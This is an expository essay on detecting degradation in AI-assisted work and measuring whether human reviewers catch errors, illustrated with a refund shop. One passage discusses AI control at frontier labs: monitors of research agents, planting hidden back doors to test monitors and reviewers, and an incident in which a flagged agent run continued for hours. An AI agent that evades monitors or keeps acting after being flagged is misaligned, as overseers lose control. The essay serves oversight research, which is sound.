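Health surveys avoid this problem because nobody acted on the predictions. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied a 2016 model of severe tooth loss to later American surveys. By 2024 its AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but actual cases had fallen from 101% to 79% of the number predicted, which fits the pattern of calibration worsening before discrimination.

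Performance can also fluctuate instead of declining steadily. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* followed a 2015 score through 2023. The score's discrimination hardly changed, but actual cases were 83% of the predicted number in 2017, 92% in 2019, 102% in 2021 and 90% in 2023. A team that corrected such a model after one bad year could have made it worse two surveys later.

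Some miscalibration can be fixed without rebuilding the model. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of Polish intensive care records from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift from structural drift. In level drift, the model's predictions are all too high or too low, and re-estimating the baseline risk corrects them. In structural drift, the importance of individual risk factors has changed, and someone has to rebuild the model. The Polish model showed level drift, since it over-predicted deaths in the last part of the period but still ranked patients well.

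All of these are conventional prediction models. A language model that drafts refund decisions may degrade differently, and few companies have published comparable records for such a system.

### When the AI gets worse during the shift

A reviewer might notice a decline that a system's tests miss. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Forty-eight people classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The paper describes them as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors and 11 were experienced doctors.

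The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in its validation tests, but they had set its recommendations by hand. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The other half had to classify the sound themselves first and could then revise their answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, had reduced over-reliance in earlier research.

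Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said they had noticed changes in the system.

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the 58% is also the share of the AI's errors that participants rejected. Yet most did not report that the AI was failing. Judging a single case and noticing a trend seem to be separate tasks. Nobody told participants whether their answers were right, so when they disagreed with the AI, they couldn't be sure which of them was wrong.

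The forcing group's first answers are a useful comparison because participants gave them without the AI's help. The accuracy of these answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks, but participants became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. They had some reason to, since they believed the AI was 96% accurate.

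In each of the four blocks, review also failed one of the two standards for success. In the first block, people using the AI were less accurate than the AI alone. In the other three, they were more accurate than the AI alone but less accurate than people working unaided.

Cognitive forcing didn't help overall. In the last block, the forcing group was right 52% of the time and the other group 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could plausibly have produced it, and it isn't strong evidence that forcing does harm.

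The design limits what the experiment can show about hospitals. Every participant saw the blocks in the same order, so the effects of order and reliability can't be separated, although the steady unassisted accuracy makes tiredness an unlikely explanation. The last block also combined AI errors with mismatched pictures, so their effects can't be separated either. Participants worked in a laboratory without a patient, and a real system would rarely go from 90% to 0% in 40 cases. A slower decline might be even harder to notice, but doctors who had used a system for months would also know its normal behaviour better.

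### Testing before each update

Neither a provider's tests nor an attentive reviewer can be relied on to detect a decline, so some researchers want the company that uses the model to run its own tests before accepting an update. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that the company first write down what the model must do, such as produce data in a valid format. It then groups its test cases by type of risk and blocks any update that scores below the required level in any group, even if the average score is good.

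They tried this with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Results for database and login functions were stable across models, while tasks that required a strict data format often failed. One database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next, which the researchers take as a possible sign that the model was changed without notice. The difference could equally be chance, because identical prompts also gave different results in their repeated runs. The trial was small and manual, and they set the pass marks by intuition.

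*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of test cases automatically whenever the model, the prompt, the search ranking or the document collection changes. The tests check for broken rules and new factual errors rather than requiring identical wording. This works for changes the team knows about. To catch the effects of other changes, *AI Assurance* recommends running the tests continuously, because no error message appears when a model starts occasionally failing to follow an instruction.

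The refund shop would soon find its samples too small again. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, it would need to check roughly 1,100 refunds with each version. Splitting the cases into groups helps locate a failure but causes more false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, 64% of harmless updates would trigger at least one, and the manager might start approving updates despite the alarms.

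A quicker test is to run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 recorded refunds and have the clerk read only those where the decisions differ. If they differ on 3% of the refunds, the clerk has 30 cases to read, which takes two and a half hours at five minutes each. This would reveal most of the negative flips in the sample, including unfamiliar errors that the clerk would otherwise first see in production. It can't reveal errors that both versions make. This technique, called replay, can also help find the cause of a rise in errors.

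The test cases must also run under realistic conditions. No number of fresh sessions would have exposed the Claude Code bug that appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and tests on a separate server would not have revealed the routing fault. The shop should therefore send some test refunds through the live system, with the final payment disabled, and include long sessions, interrupted sessions and requests with missing data.

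Releasing an update to a few customers first limits the damage but is slow to reveal small changes. If the new version handles 5% of refunds, or 50 a day, a rise in errors from 2% to 4% means two wrong proposals a day instead of one. The shop would need about three weeks to collect the 1,100 cases needed to detect that rise. A fault that breaks half of all foreign refunds would show up much sooner, if some of the 50 are foreign and somebody checks them.

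## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

Testing an update shows how well the assistant works, but not how well the clerk checks it. The approval rate doesn't show that either.

Suppose two clerks each review 1,000 refund requests, 20 of which should be refused. Clerk A refuses 16 of those 20, along with 4 valid requests. Clerk B refuses 20 requests at random without reading any, and on average only 0.4 of them are invalid. Both clerks approve 98% of requests, but A makes 8 mistakes (4 wrong payments and 4 wrong refusals) while B makes about 39, nearly twice the 20 that would result from approving every request unread.

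Approval rates are somewhat more useful when they follow the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The reviews came from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten submissions, and the study compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. Approval rates were higher in the later halves, which the study interprets as habituation, but the agents may have improved or the reviewers may have learned which tasks to give the agents.

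### Spotting errors and being willing to reject

Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers use to separate sensitivity from the criterion, also gives the shop a way to score its clerk. Rejecting a wrong refund is a hit, and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm. The hit rate is therefore the catch rate, h. The theory assumes that each refund makes the clerk more or less suspicious, that wrong refunds arouse more suspicion on average, and that the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, c, reflects how suspicious the clerk must be before rejecting:

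d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A higher c means the clerk is more reluctant to reject.

Clerk A has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 4/980, or 0.4%, which gives d' = 0.84 + 2.65, or about 3.5. Clerk B rejects 2% of wrong refunds and 2% of right ones, so d' is 0. The table also shows two ways in which A's catch rate could later fall to 50%:

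| Clerk | Wrong refunds stopped (of 20) | Correct refunds refused (of 980) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 19.6 | 0 | 2.1 |
| A, now more reluctant to reject | 10 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| A, now worse at spotting errors | 10 | 35 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

A manager who measured only the catch rate could not tell a clerk who has become reluctant to reject payments from one who has become worse at spotting errors, and the remedies differ. People adjust their criterion to the payoffs, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, so a reluctant clerk may only need to hear that the shop prefers a few needless queries to a wrong payment. Returning to the old criterion would restore the 80% catch rate, with 4 wrongful refusals a day. A clerk who has become worse at spotting errors needs more time, better evidence on the screen or training. Urging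 that clerk to reject more would also restore the 80% catch rate, but with about 165 wrongful refusals a day.

A single d' can hide large differences between kinds of error. A clerk may easily spot wrong amounts but be unable to spot a wrong refund if the phone note about it never reached the screen, so the shop should calculate d' for each kind. It should also pool several weeks of data, because on a day without false alarms the formula gives no usable value, since z of 0% is minus infinity.

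Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a general framework for human oversight. They argue that oversight can't be effective unless people reliably detect errors, and they include unfair outputs among the errors. Somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can tell which outputs are unfair. Suppose the assistant refuses foreign customers twice as often as domestic ones because their requests more often arrive after the deadline. If a clerk overturns some of those refusals, the reversals count as hits if the standard is equal refusal rates, but as false alarms if it is equal treatment of equally late requests.

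Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that AI recommendations shifted people's criterion in a way that accuracy alone would not have revealed. They had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, some explored the evidence with AI tools but got no recommendation, and some had no help. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation had a lower criterion, meaning they needed less evidence to say that the theme was there, so they made a different mix of errors. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. The study measured the criterion for accepting a theme rather than for overruling the AI, so it doesn't measure rubber-stamping directly.

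### Planting known errors

To calculate h, the shop has to know which refunds are wrong, but it relies on the clerk to find that out. Seeded errors solve this problem because the shop plants them and so knows where they are. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) calls this a reliance drill and compares it to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff.

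The shop first chooses the errors for the test. Mistakes that clerks once missed are realistic, but a test using only those will be harder than the real work, so the shop should also include errors that clerks caught. Hunter and colleagues show that a language model can also write errors on request, such as a wrong diagnosis with a convincing explanation. This is quick, but a model's deliberate mistakes may not resemble its accidental ones.

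The planted errors should go in both directions. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested 1,339 Greek teachers with wrongly marked exam answers, in an experiment described in Jang's Korean newspaper article *젊고 똑똑할수록 AI에 더 잘 낚인다?*. When an answer worth 8 out of 10 had been marked 5, teachers' own marks were 22% further from the true mark if they believed an AI, rather than a colleague, had given the 5. When an answer worth 2 had been marked 5, they corrected it about equally whether they believed an AI or a colleague had marked it. A shop that planted only overpayments wouldn't discover that its clerk lets the assistant refuse valid refunds.

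Each test case with a planted error needs a plausible order number, customer message and history, and has to arrive in the ordinary queue. To be fair to the clerks, the shop should tell them that it plants errors, but not when. It should use each test case only once, because clerks talk to each other.

The shop also has to stop the seeds from taking effect. The payment tool must block payment of a seed even after the clerk approves it, and the shop should test this block before relying on it. The seeds must also stay out of the accounts and any store of precedents the assistant learns from. In some work, no block is safe enough. Hunter and colleagues would never run a live drill in nuclear command, and they suggest that hospitals time drills to avoid emergencies or let doctors suspend them.

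Whoever scores the reviewers needs a rule for what counts as a catch. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers of medical papers found only 27% of the errors that researchers had planted. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% in the same papers. But nobody had asked the human reviewers to list every error, and some may have stopped at the first flaw serious enough to reject the paper. At the refund shop, a rejection is enough to stop the payment, but the clerk's stated reason shows whether they found the planted error or rejected the refund by luck.

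The number of seeds determines how precise the result is. With n seeds, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n)

If the clerk catches 40 of 50 seeds, h is 80% with a margin of error of 11 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 70% or 90%. Halving the margin takes four times as many seeds. If the shop divides the 50 seeds evenly among five kinds of error, each kind gets ten, and the margin for each is about 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in h from 80% to 60%, the shop needs about 80 seeds before the change and 80 after it.

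Seeds measure only how often the clerk catches errors. A second person can find the false-alarm rate by re-examining the refunds the clerk rejected, only about 20 a day.

### Fake weapons in airport baggage

Airports have routinely tested screeners with planted threats for decades. In threat image projection, software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately identifies the threat as fake, and the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million such tests on 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The fake threats appeared in 2.9% of bags.

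The airport also regularly sent people through with actual prohibited items, so Buser and colleagues could check whether scores on the seeded tests predicted how well screeners found real ones. Screeners found 79% of the real items, and a screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding one. An earlier study had found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this is the best evidence so far that seeded tests measure the ability to find real items, though it comes from a single airport.

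Comparing individual screeners took far more than 50 tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences in skill. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups, took about 100 fake images per screener. Reaching 0.8, the usual minimum when a score has consequences for the person, took an average of 214, and reaching 0.9 took 481. If the refund shop planted ten errors a day among five clerks, it would need about five months to give each clerk 214. It could estimate the team's catch rate much sooner, but 50 planted errors would be too few to decide which clerks need retraining.

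Scores at the airport rose over the four years until many screeners were near the maximum. The screeners may have become more skilled, but they may also have learned to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. Reviewers at the refund desk could also learn to recognise the seeds, so a rising score there is evidence of better reviewing only if the seeds are new.

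Continuous seeding can also show when reviewers miss errors. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of projected threats in which, when the workload was high, screeners' hit rate started to fall after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on.

### Seeded tests of people who review AI

Several researchers have planted AI errors in one-off experiments, but few organisations seem to do so routinely. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform with good, mediocre and poor AI output. Testing across this range is useful because a catch rate measured with one version of an assistant may not hold for the next.

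AI companies now let AI agents do much of their research and rely on other AI systems to monitor those agents. People review a small part of what the monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes planting flaws such as a hidden back door in the agents' work and reporting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Apollo has already tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers. OpenAI lists reliability standards for those reviewers as future work.

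Planting a flaw in the agent's work measures q × h, the chance that the flaw reaches a person (q) times the chance that the person then stops it (h). Placing the flaw directly in the reviewer's queue measures only h. The difference is large at Anthropic, where the monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week and people read about 50. If further filtering chose those 50 at random, a planted flaw that had been flagged would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. The filtering is presumably much better than random, but a company that planted flaws only in the agent's work could run the test for months and learn almost nothing about its human reviewers.

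### Objections to planted errors

Seeded errors can look artificial. Airport screeners in one study judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic, which could make the fakes easier to find than real weapons. People may also be more careful when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect seeded tests to overstate real detection. The shop can check how realistic its seeds are by showing a clerk a mix of seeded and real errors afterwards and asking which are which. If the clerk does no better than chance, the seeds' appearance probably isn't inflating the score.

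Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people miss a smaller share of them when they are common. Airports want this effect and use fake threats partly to keep screeners alert. But the clerk's measured catch rate may fall if the shop stops planting errors. Adding ten planted errors to 1,000 refunds a day raises the share of wrong ones only from 2% to about 3%. Raising it to 10% would take about 89 planted errors a day.

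Every seed uses attention that could have gone to a real refund, but at 29 seconds a case, ten seeds take only about five minutes a day. A shop that has sensibly cut its clerk's caseload has to wait longer to find out whether the change worked. A clerk who spends five minutes on each refund sees at most 96 a day. At the airport's rate of roughly 3%, that clerk would get about three seeds a day and need more than three weeks to reach 50.

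Hunter and colleagues also worry that staff who expect to be tricked may become anxious, reject good advice, or turn to outside AI tools that nobody monitors. The researchers recommend explaining each drill afterwards and starting with mild responses to misses, such as a warning. If the shop punishes clerks for missing planted errors but not for rejecting good advice, the clerks have good reason to reject too much.

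### Time, second opinions and confidence

Decision time is easy to record, and a short one can sometimes show that the reviewer didn't examine the case. If opening the order record takes ten seconds, a clerk who approved the order in two didn't open it. A long decision time is weak evidence of examination, because the clerk may have been away from the desk. Even real deliberation may not improve accuracy. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people exploring the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision and people who got a plain recommendation took 28.9, with no significant difference in accuracy. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* spent longer on defects they caught, but this was partly because they then had to fix them.

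When an agent acts before anyone reviews it, a correct judgment shouldn't count as a catch if it comes too late to prevent the harm, so the time taken to stop the agent matters. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

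In a blind second review, another clerk decides the same refunds without seeing the first clerk's decision or the assistant's proposal. Unlike seeding, this finds naturally occurring errors. Suppose the first clerk catches 12 wrong refunds, the second catches 10, and 8 of these are caught by both. The first clerk caught 8 of the second's 10, which suggests that the first clerk's catch rate is 80% and that there are 15 errors in total, including one that both missed. This assumes that the two clerks miss errors independently. If neither can see the phone log, they will both miss the same duplicate refunds, and the estimated catch rate will be too high.

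Reid and colleagues recommend a version in which reviewers get as much time and information as they need, and the organisation compares their findings with what reviewers caught under the normal workload. This can uncover errors that a second hurried clerk would miss, but it's slow. At a 2% error rate, finding 15 errors means checking about 750 refunds, which takes more than 60 hours at five minutes each.

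Agreement between reviewers is a weaker measure because people can agree and be wrong. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* points out that five people with the same misunderstanding will agree very consistently. Agreement is also high when nearly everything is correct. Two clerks who each reject 2% of refunds at random agree on about 96% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that subtracts agreement expected by chance, would give them about 0. But kappa can't correct for two clerks who agree because they both followed the assistant. In an experiment the article cites, seeing an AI's suggested label made workers more confident and pulled their answers towards the suggestion, but didn't make them faster.

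Reviewers' own accounts are the least useful measure of h. In *Looks Fine to Me*, most participants who handed in a faulty function were confident in it. The Greek teachers said they were sceptical of AI marking, yet they deferred to it when it was too harsh. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes an experiment in which 225 physicians received advice on written cases. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only 2 of the 225 detected the manipulation. Reviewers can still help explain *why* they miss errors, because they know which screens are confusing and which targets make them rush.

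Errors discovered after review are the most realistic evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record every defect found in AI-generated work, how serious it was, how long it took to find and what kind of human review the work had received. The shop could keep the same records for refunds, but few overpayments would ever be discovered.

### What the law requires of a reviewer

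Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. For some biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

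These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the stand-alone uses and medical devices among the products.

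The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies. Article 22, as quoted in SafeAIPro's *AI human oversight*, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Courts have looked at what the person actually contributes. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate certain drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. So having an employee click "approve" doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. A $60 refund probably falls outside both laws, but a bank using the same arrangement for loans would have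 to comply with them.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, says effective oversight has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A company can test this by counting mistakes with and without the reviewer. Clerk A would pass because he or she cut mistakes from 20 to 8, while Clerk B would fail because mistakes rose to 39.

Other requirements need different evidence. Seeded errors can show whether reviewers detect anomalies and override the system, and a timed drill can show whether they can stop it. Blind second review is suited to checking the rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match. Awareness of automation bias is harder to test usefully. A quiz can show that reviewers know about the bias, but the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan presumably knew about it, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

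Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with experiments that test whether reviewers catch errors. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have had training, but not that anyone catches errors. Experiments can show this, but they cost more, need expertise that small companies lack, and may produce results that don't apply to another workplace. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest starting with a checklist and testing people when it leaves doubt. That seems too lenient where an error could do serious harm, because a reviewer who approves everything could pass a checklist without raising any doubt.

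Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 sets a minimum catch rate, so a company can't prove compliance just by reporting that h is 80%. Negligence law may put more pressure on companies to measure it. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies a test from American courts, under which a company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Ten seeds a day would cost the refund shop at most $20 in wages, even if each took five minutes. If the results led the shop to raise its catch rate from 50% to 80%, it would stop 6 more wrong refunds a day, worth $360. But a company that measures a low catch rate and changes nothing has created evidence that it knew its review didn't work, which may be one reason so few companies publish the figure.

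## Finding which part failed when errors increase

Suppose the refund shop does measure its clerk and act on the results, and for months only about 4 wrong refunds a day go out, or 0.4% of proposals. Then an accountant checks a random sample of recent payments against every record the shop has and estimates that 16 a day are going out, or 1.6%. At least four explanations fit the formula for escaped errors, e(1 − qh), exactly:

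| What happened | Error rate, e | Review share, q | Catch rate, h | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 2% | 100% | 80% | 0.4% |
| The assistant got worse | 8% | 100% | 80% | 1.6% |
| The clerk got worse | 2% | 100% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Fewer cases reached the clerk | 2% | 25% | 80% | 1.6% |
| The assistant and the clerk both slipped | 4% | 100% | 60% | 1.6% |

These failures need different remedies. A better model wouldn't get a clerk who has stopped reading to start again, and training the clerk wouldn't affect the 750 refunds a day that the clerk no longer sees.

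### Measuring each part separately

To find e, the assistant's error rate, a second person audits a random sample of its proposals before the clerk has changed any. In a sample of 200, about 4 will be wrong if that rate is unchanged, 8 if it has doubled and 16 if it has quadrupled. Sixteen errors would be hard to explain by chance, but 8 might be chance, because even at the old rate about one sample in twenty contains 8 or more.

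The auditor needs to run a separate search. Otherwise, when the assistant misses a phone note showing that a refund is a duplicate, the audit will miss the duplicate too and underestimate e.

The escalation log shows how many proposals reached the clerk, so the shop can see a fall from 1,000 a day to 250 without any sampling. But q in the formula is the share of *wrong* proposals that reach the clerk, and the log doesn't record which ones were wrong. To estimate q, the shop can take the wrong proposals found in the audit, look them up in the log, and count how many the rule escalated. With 4 wrong proposals in a sample, the estimate is very rough, so the shop may have to pool several weeks of samples.

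Placing seeded errors in the clerk's queue measures h, the clerk's catch rate. Of 50 seeded errors, a clerk with the old catch rate stops about 40, one who has slipped to 60% stops about 30, and one who has slipped to 20% stops about 10. The hardest case to recognise is when both the assistant and the clerk have got worse, because each change is moderate and either could be mistaken for chance.

The three results can also be used to check one another. If the audit gives 2%, the log 100% and the seeds 80%, the formula predicts 4 wrong refunds a day. If 16 are going out, the measurements don't explain about 12 of them. The payment tool may be altering correct approvals, records may be changing while refunds wait, or the real errors may be harder to spot than the seeds. A good first step is to compare each wrong payment with the proposal the clerk approved. If the amount or the payee differs,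 the fault arose after approval.

### Dating the change

If e has risen, the next step is to find out when. A control chart, which factories have used since the 1920s, helps separate a real rise from ordinary luck. The shop plots the share of audited proposals that were wrong each week and draws a limit above the usual share, p:

upper limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of proposals audited that week. With p = 2% and n = 300, the limit is about 4.4%, so 14 wrong proposals in a week would cross it. At the usual error rate, that would happen about once in six years. If the rate jumps to 8%, about 24 of the 300 will be wrong, and the first full week will almost certainly cross the limit. If the rate only doubles, an average week has 12 wrong proposals, and it takes about three weeks for one to cross the limit. At five minutes each, the audits take 25 hours a week, so a small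 shop may have to audit fewer proposals and detect increases more slowly.

A running total better shows when a modest rise began. Suppose the audits find 6, 5, 7, 10, 12, 11 and 13 wrong proposals over seven weeks. No week crosses the limit, but the running total of the excess over the usual 6 goes 0, −1, 0, 4, 10, 15, 22. The total stays near zero for three weeks and then climbs, so the change probably came around the start of the fourth week.

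No official standard sets how often to check. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories and lists detecting drift, logging across distributed infrastructure and choosing the best interval between checks as unsolved problems. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, which the report does not provide. Its "human factors" category covers whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality, not whether a reviewer catches errors, so a shop could follow all six categories without measuring h.

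### Comparing the date with the change log

Once the manager knows the date when errors increased, they can check a log for what changed around then. The log should cover changes to the model, the prompt, the document collection, the tools, their permissions and the escalation rule. It should also include events outside the software, such as a new clerk, a sale or a courier strike.

A change that coincides with a rise in errors is only a possible cause. The log is nearly enough to identify the cause if the shop made one change in the fourth week, but it hardly narrows the search if the shop made ten. When engineers release a change to a few customers at a time, any errors it causes increase slowly, and the increase begins well before it is visible on the chart. The log also won't include changes that the model's provider made without notice.

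Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper without experiments, propose a statistic for comparing two successive versions of a system:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request, and g is the kind of outcome a version chooses for it, such as paying, refusing or escalating. D is the share of requests for which the two versions choose differently. The shop can estimate D by running both versions on the same recorded requests.

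D can reveal a change that doesn't show up in the totals. Suppose the old and new versions each escalate 300 of 1,000 refunds, so the escalation log looks normal. If the new version lets 60 refunds proceed automatically that the old one sent to the clerk, and escalates 60 others instead, D is 12%. The 60 that no longer reach the clerk could include most of the wrong ones. A high D isn't a fault in itself, since the new choices may be better, but the shop can use the comparison to find the 120 refunds to read.

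Abbas and colleagues point out that D misses changes in content, since a proposal to pay $60 and a proposal to pay $600 both count as paying. The assistant may also choose differently when given the same request twice, so the shop should first run the old version twice on the same requests and measure D between the runs. If that gives 2%, a D of 3% between the old and new versions is weak evidence that they differ.

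### Replaying cases with one part restored

To test a suspected component, the shop replays recorded cases from after the rise in errors, using cases for which the audit has established the right answer. It restores that component to its earlier version and leaves everything else as it is now. The payment tool must run in a test account so that nobody gets paid twice.

Imagine that 48 of 600 audited proposals were wrong, which is 8%. Rerunning all 600 gives 47 errors with nothing restored, 45 with the old model, 48 with the old prompt, and 46 with the old tool versions. Restoring last month's document collection gives 14, close to the 12 expected at the old error rate, so something in the documents caused most of the rise. If 400 documents changed and one of them caused the errors, the shop can find it in about nine rounds by restoring half of the changes, checking whether the errors go away,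 and repeating the process on the half that contains the faulty document.

Restoring the old permissions rarely changes what the assistant proposes, but it shows which wrong payments the old limits would have blocked. If nothing the shop restores reduces the errors, the requests may have changed. The shop can check this by rerunning some requests from before the errors increased.

The assistant has to work from the records as they stood at the time. If it reads today's database, it will find the phone refund that a colleague has since entered and refuse the duplicate refund. The error will then disappear even though nobody restored anything, and the manager may attribute the error to chance.

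Sometimes the cause is chance. A language model can give different answers to the same input, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that a test may pass once and fail the next time with no change to the system. If an engineer restores the old prompt, replays one bad refund and gets the right answer, they have learned very little about whether the new prompt caused the error, because the assistant might have got it right on a second try anyway.

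*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well 13 models could pick out and correct a faulty step in a failed agent run. The researchers built a simulated retail back office in which agents issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records, and collected 62 failed runs averaging 66 steps. Each model read a failed run, picked one step and proposed a replacement action. Software restored the exact state before that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue, repeating this five times. It then did the same with the agent's original action as a control. The score was the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action.

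The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), though the differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. More important for the refund shop is the placebo result: when the researchers chose a step at random and repeated the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo for comparison, a useless correction would appear to fix more than a quarter of the failures. The researchers had selected failures that were hard to recover from, so ordinary ones probably disappear more often when replayed.

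The problem is worse with better agents. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but found only 3 in 210 first attempts that it repeated consistently. When they replayed those 3 cases, the agent still succeeded at least 60% of the time. When most failures are one-off, the shop can't find the cause by replaying a single case and has to compare error rates over hundreds of cases, as in the example with 600.

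### The records this requires

To replay a refund and trace what happened to it, the shop needs to keep:

- the customer's request, and the order and payment records as the assistant read them, with their version numbers
- the search queries, the documents returned and their versions, and the next few results that didn't make the cut
- the model's name, version and settings, and the full text of the prompt
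- the description and version of each tool, the exact calls and replies, and the account's permissions at that moment
- the proposal, the stated confidence, and the version and result of the escalation rule
- what the clerk's screen showed, when the clerk opened and decided the case, and the reason for any rejection
- what the payment tool actually did, and when anyone found a mistake

Finding which part failed also requires old copies of the prompt, the document collection and the tools, because a version number doesn't help if nobody can run that version. The old model is the hardest part to keep available, since its provider may have retired it.

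Failures are harder to trace when the record is incomplete. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tested tools that diagnose failed agents and found that missing information cut their accuracy at naming the faulty step by 76%. Accuracy at naming which of several agents was responsible fell by only 22%, presumably because an agent's role is often clear from the remaining information.

### Causes and how to confirm them

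| Cause | Sign it leaves | Test that confirms it | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model got worse | Errors rise across many kinds of refund from one date | Replay recorded cases with the old model | A prompt edit released the same day |
| Customers send new kinds of request | Errors rise only among the new requests | Run old requests through the present system, which should do as well as before | A worse model |
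| Context goes stale | Errors become more common the longer a refund waits | Compare the record at the time of the proposal with the record at payment | A careless clerk |
| The search misses a document | The citations are genuine but the conclusion is wrong | Add the missing document and run the case again | Bad reasoning by the model |
| A tool has a new effect | The payment differs from what the clerk approved | Send the same call to both versions in a test account | A wrong proposal |
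| An account gained permissions | Errors are no more frequent, but some cause larger or new kinds of loss | Compare the account's permissions on the two dates | A tool with a new effect |
| The escalation rule misses errors | Most wrong payments are ones that nobody reviewed | Run the old and new rules on the same audited proposals | A less attentive clerk |
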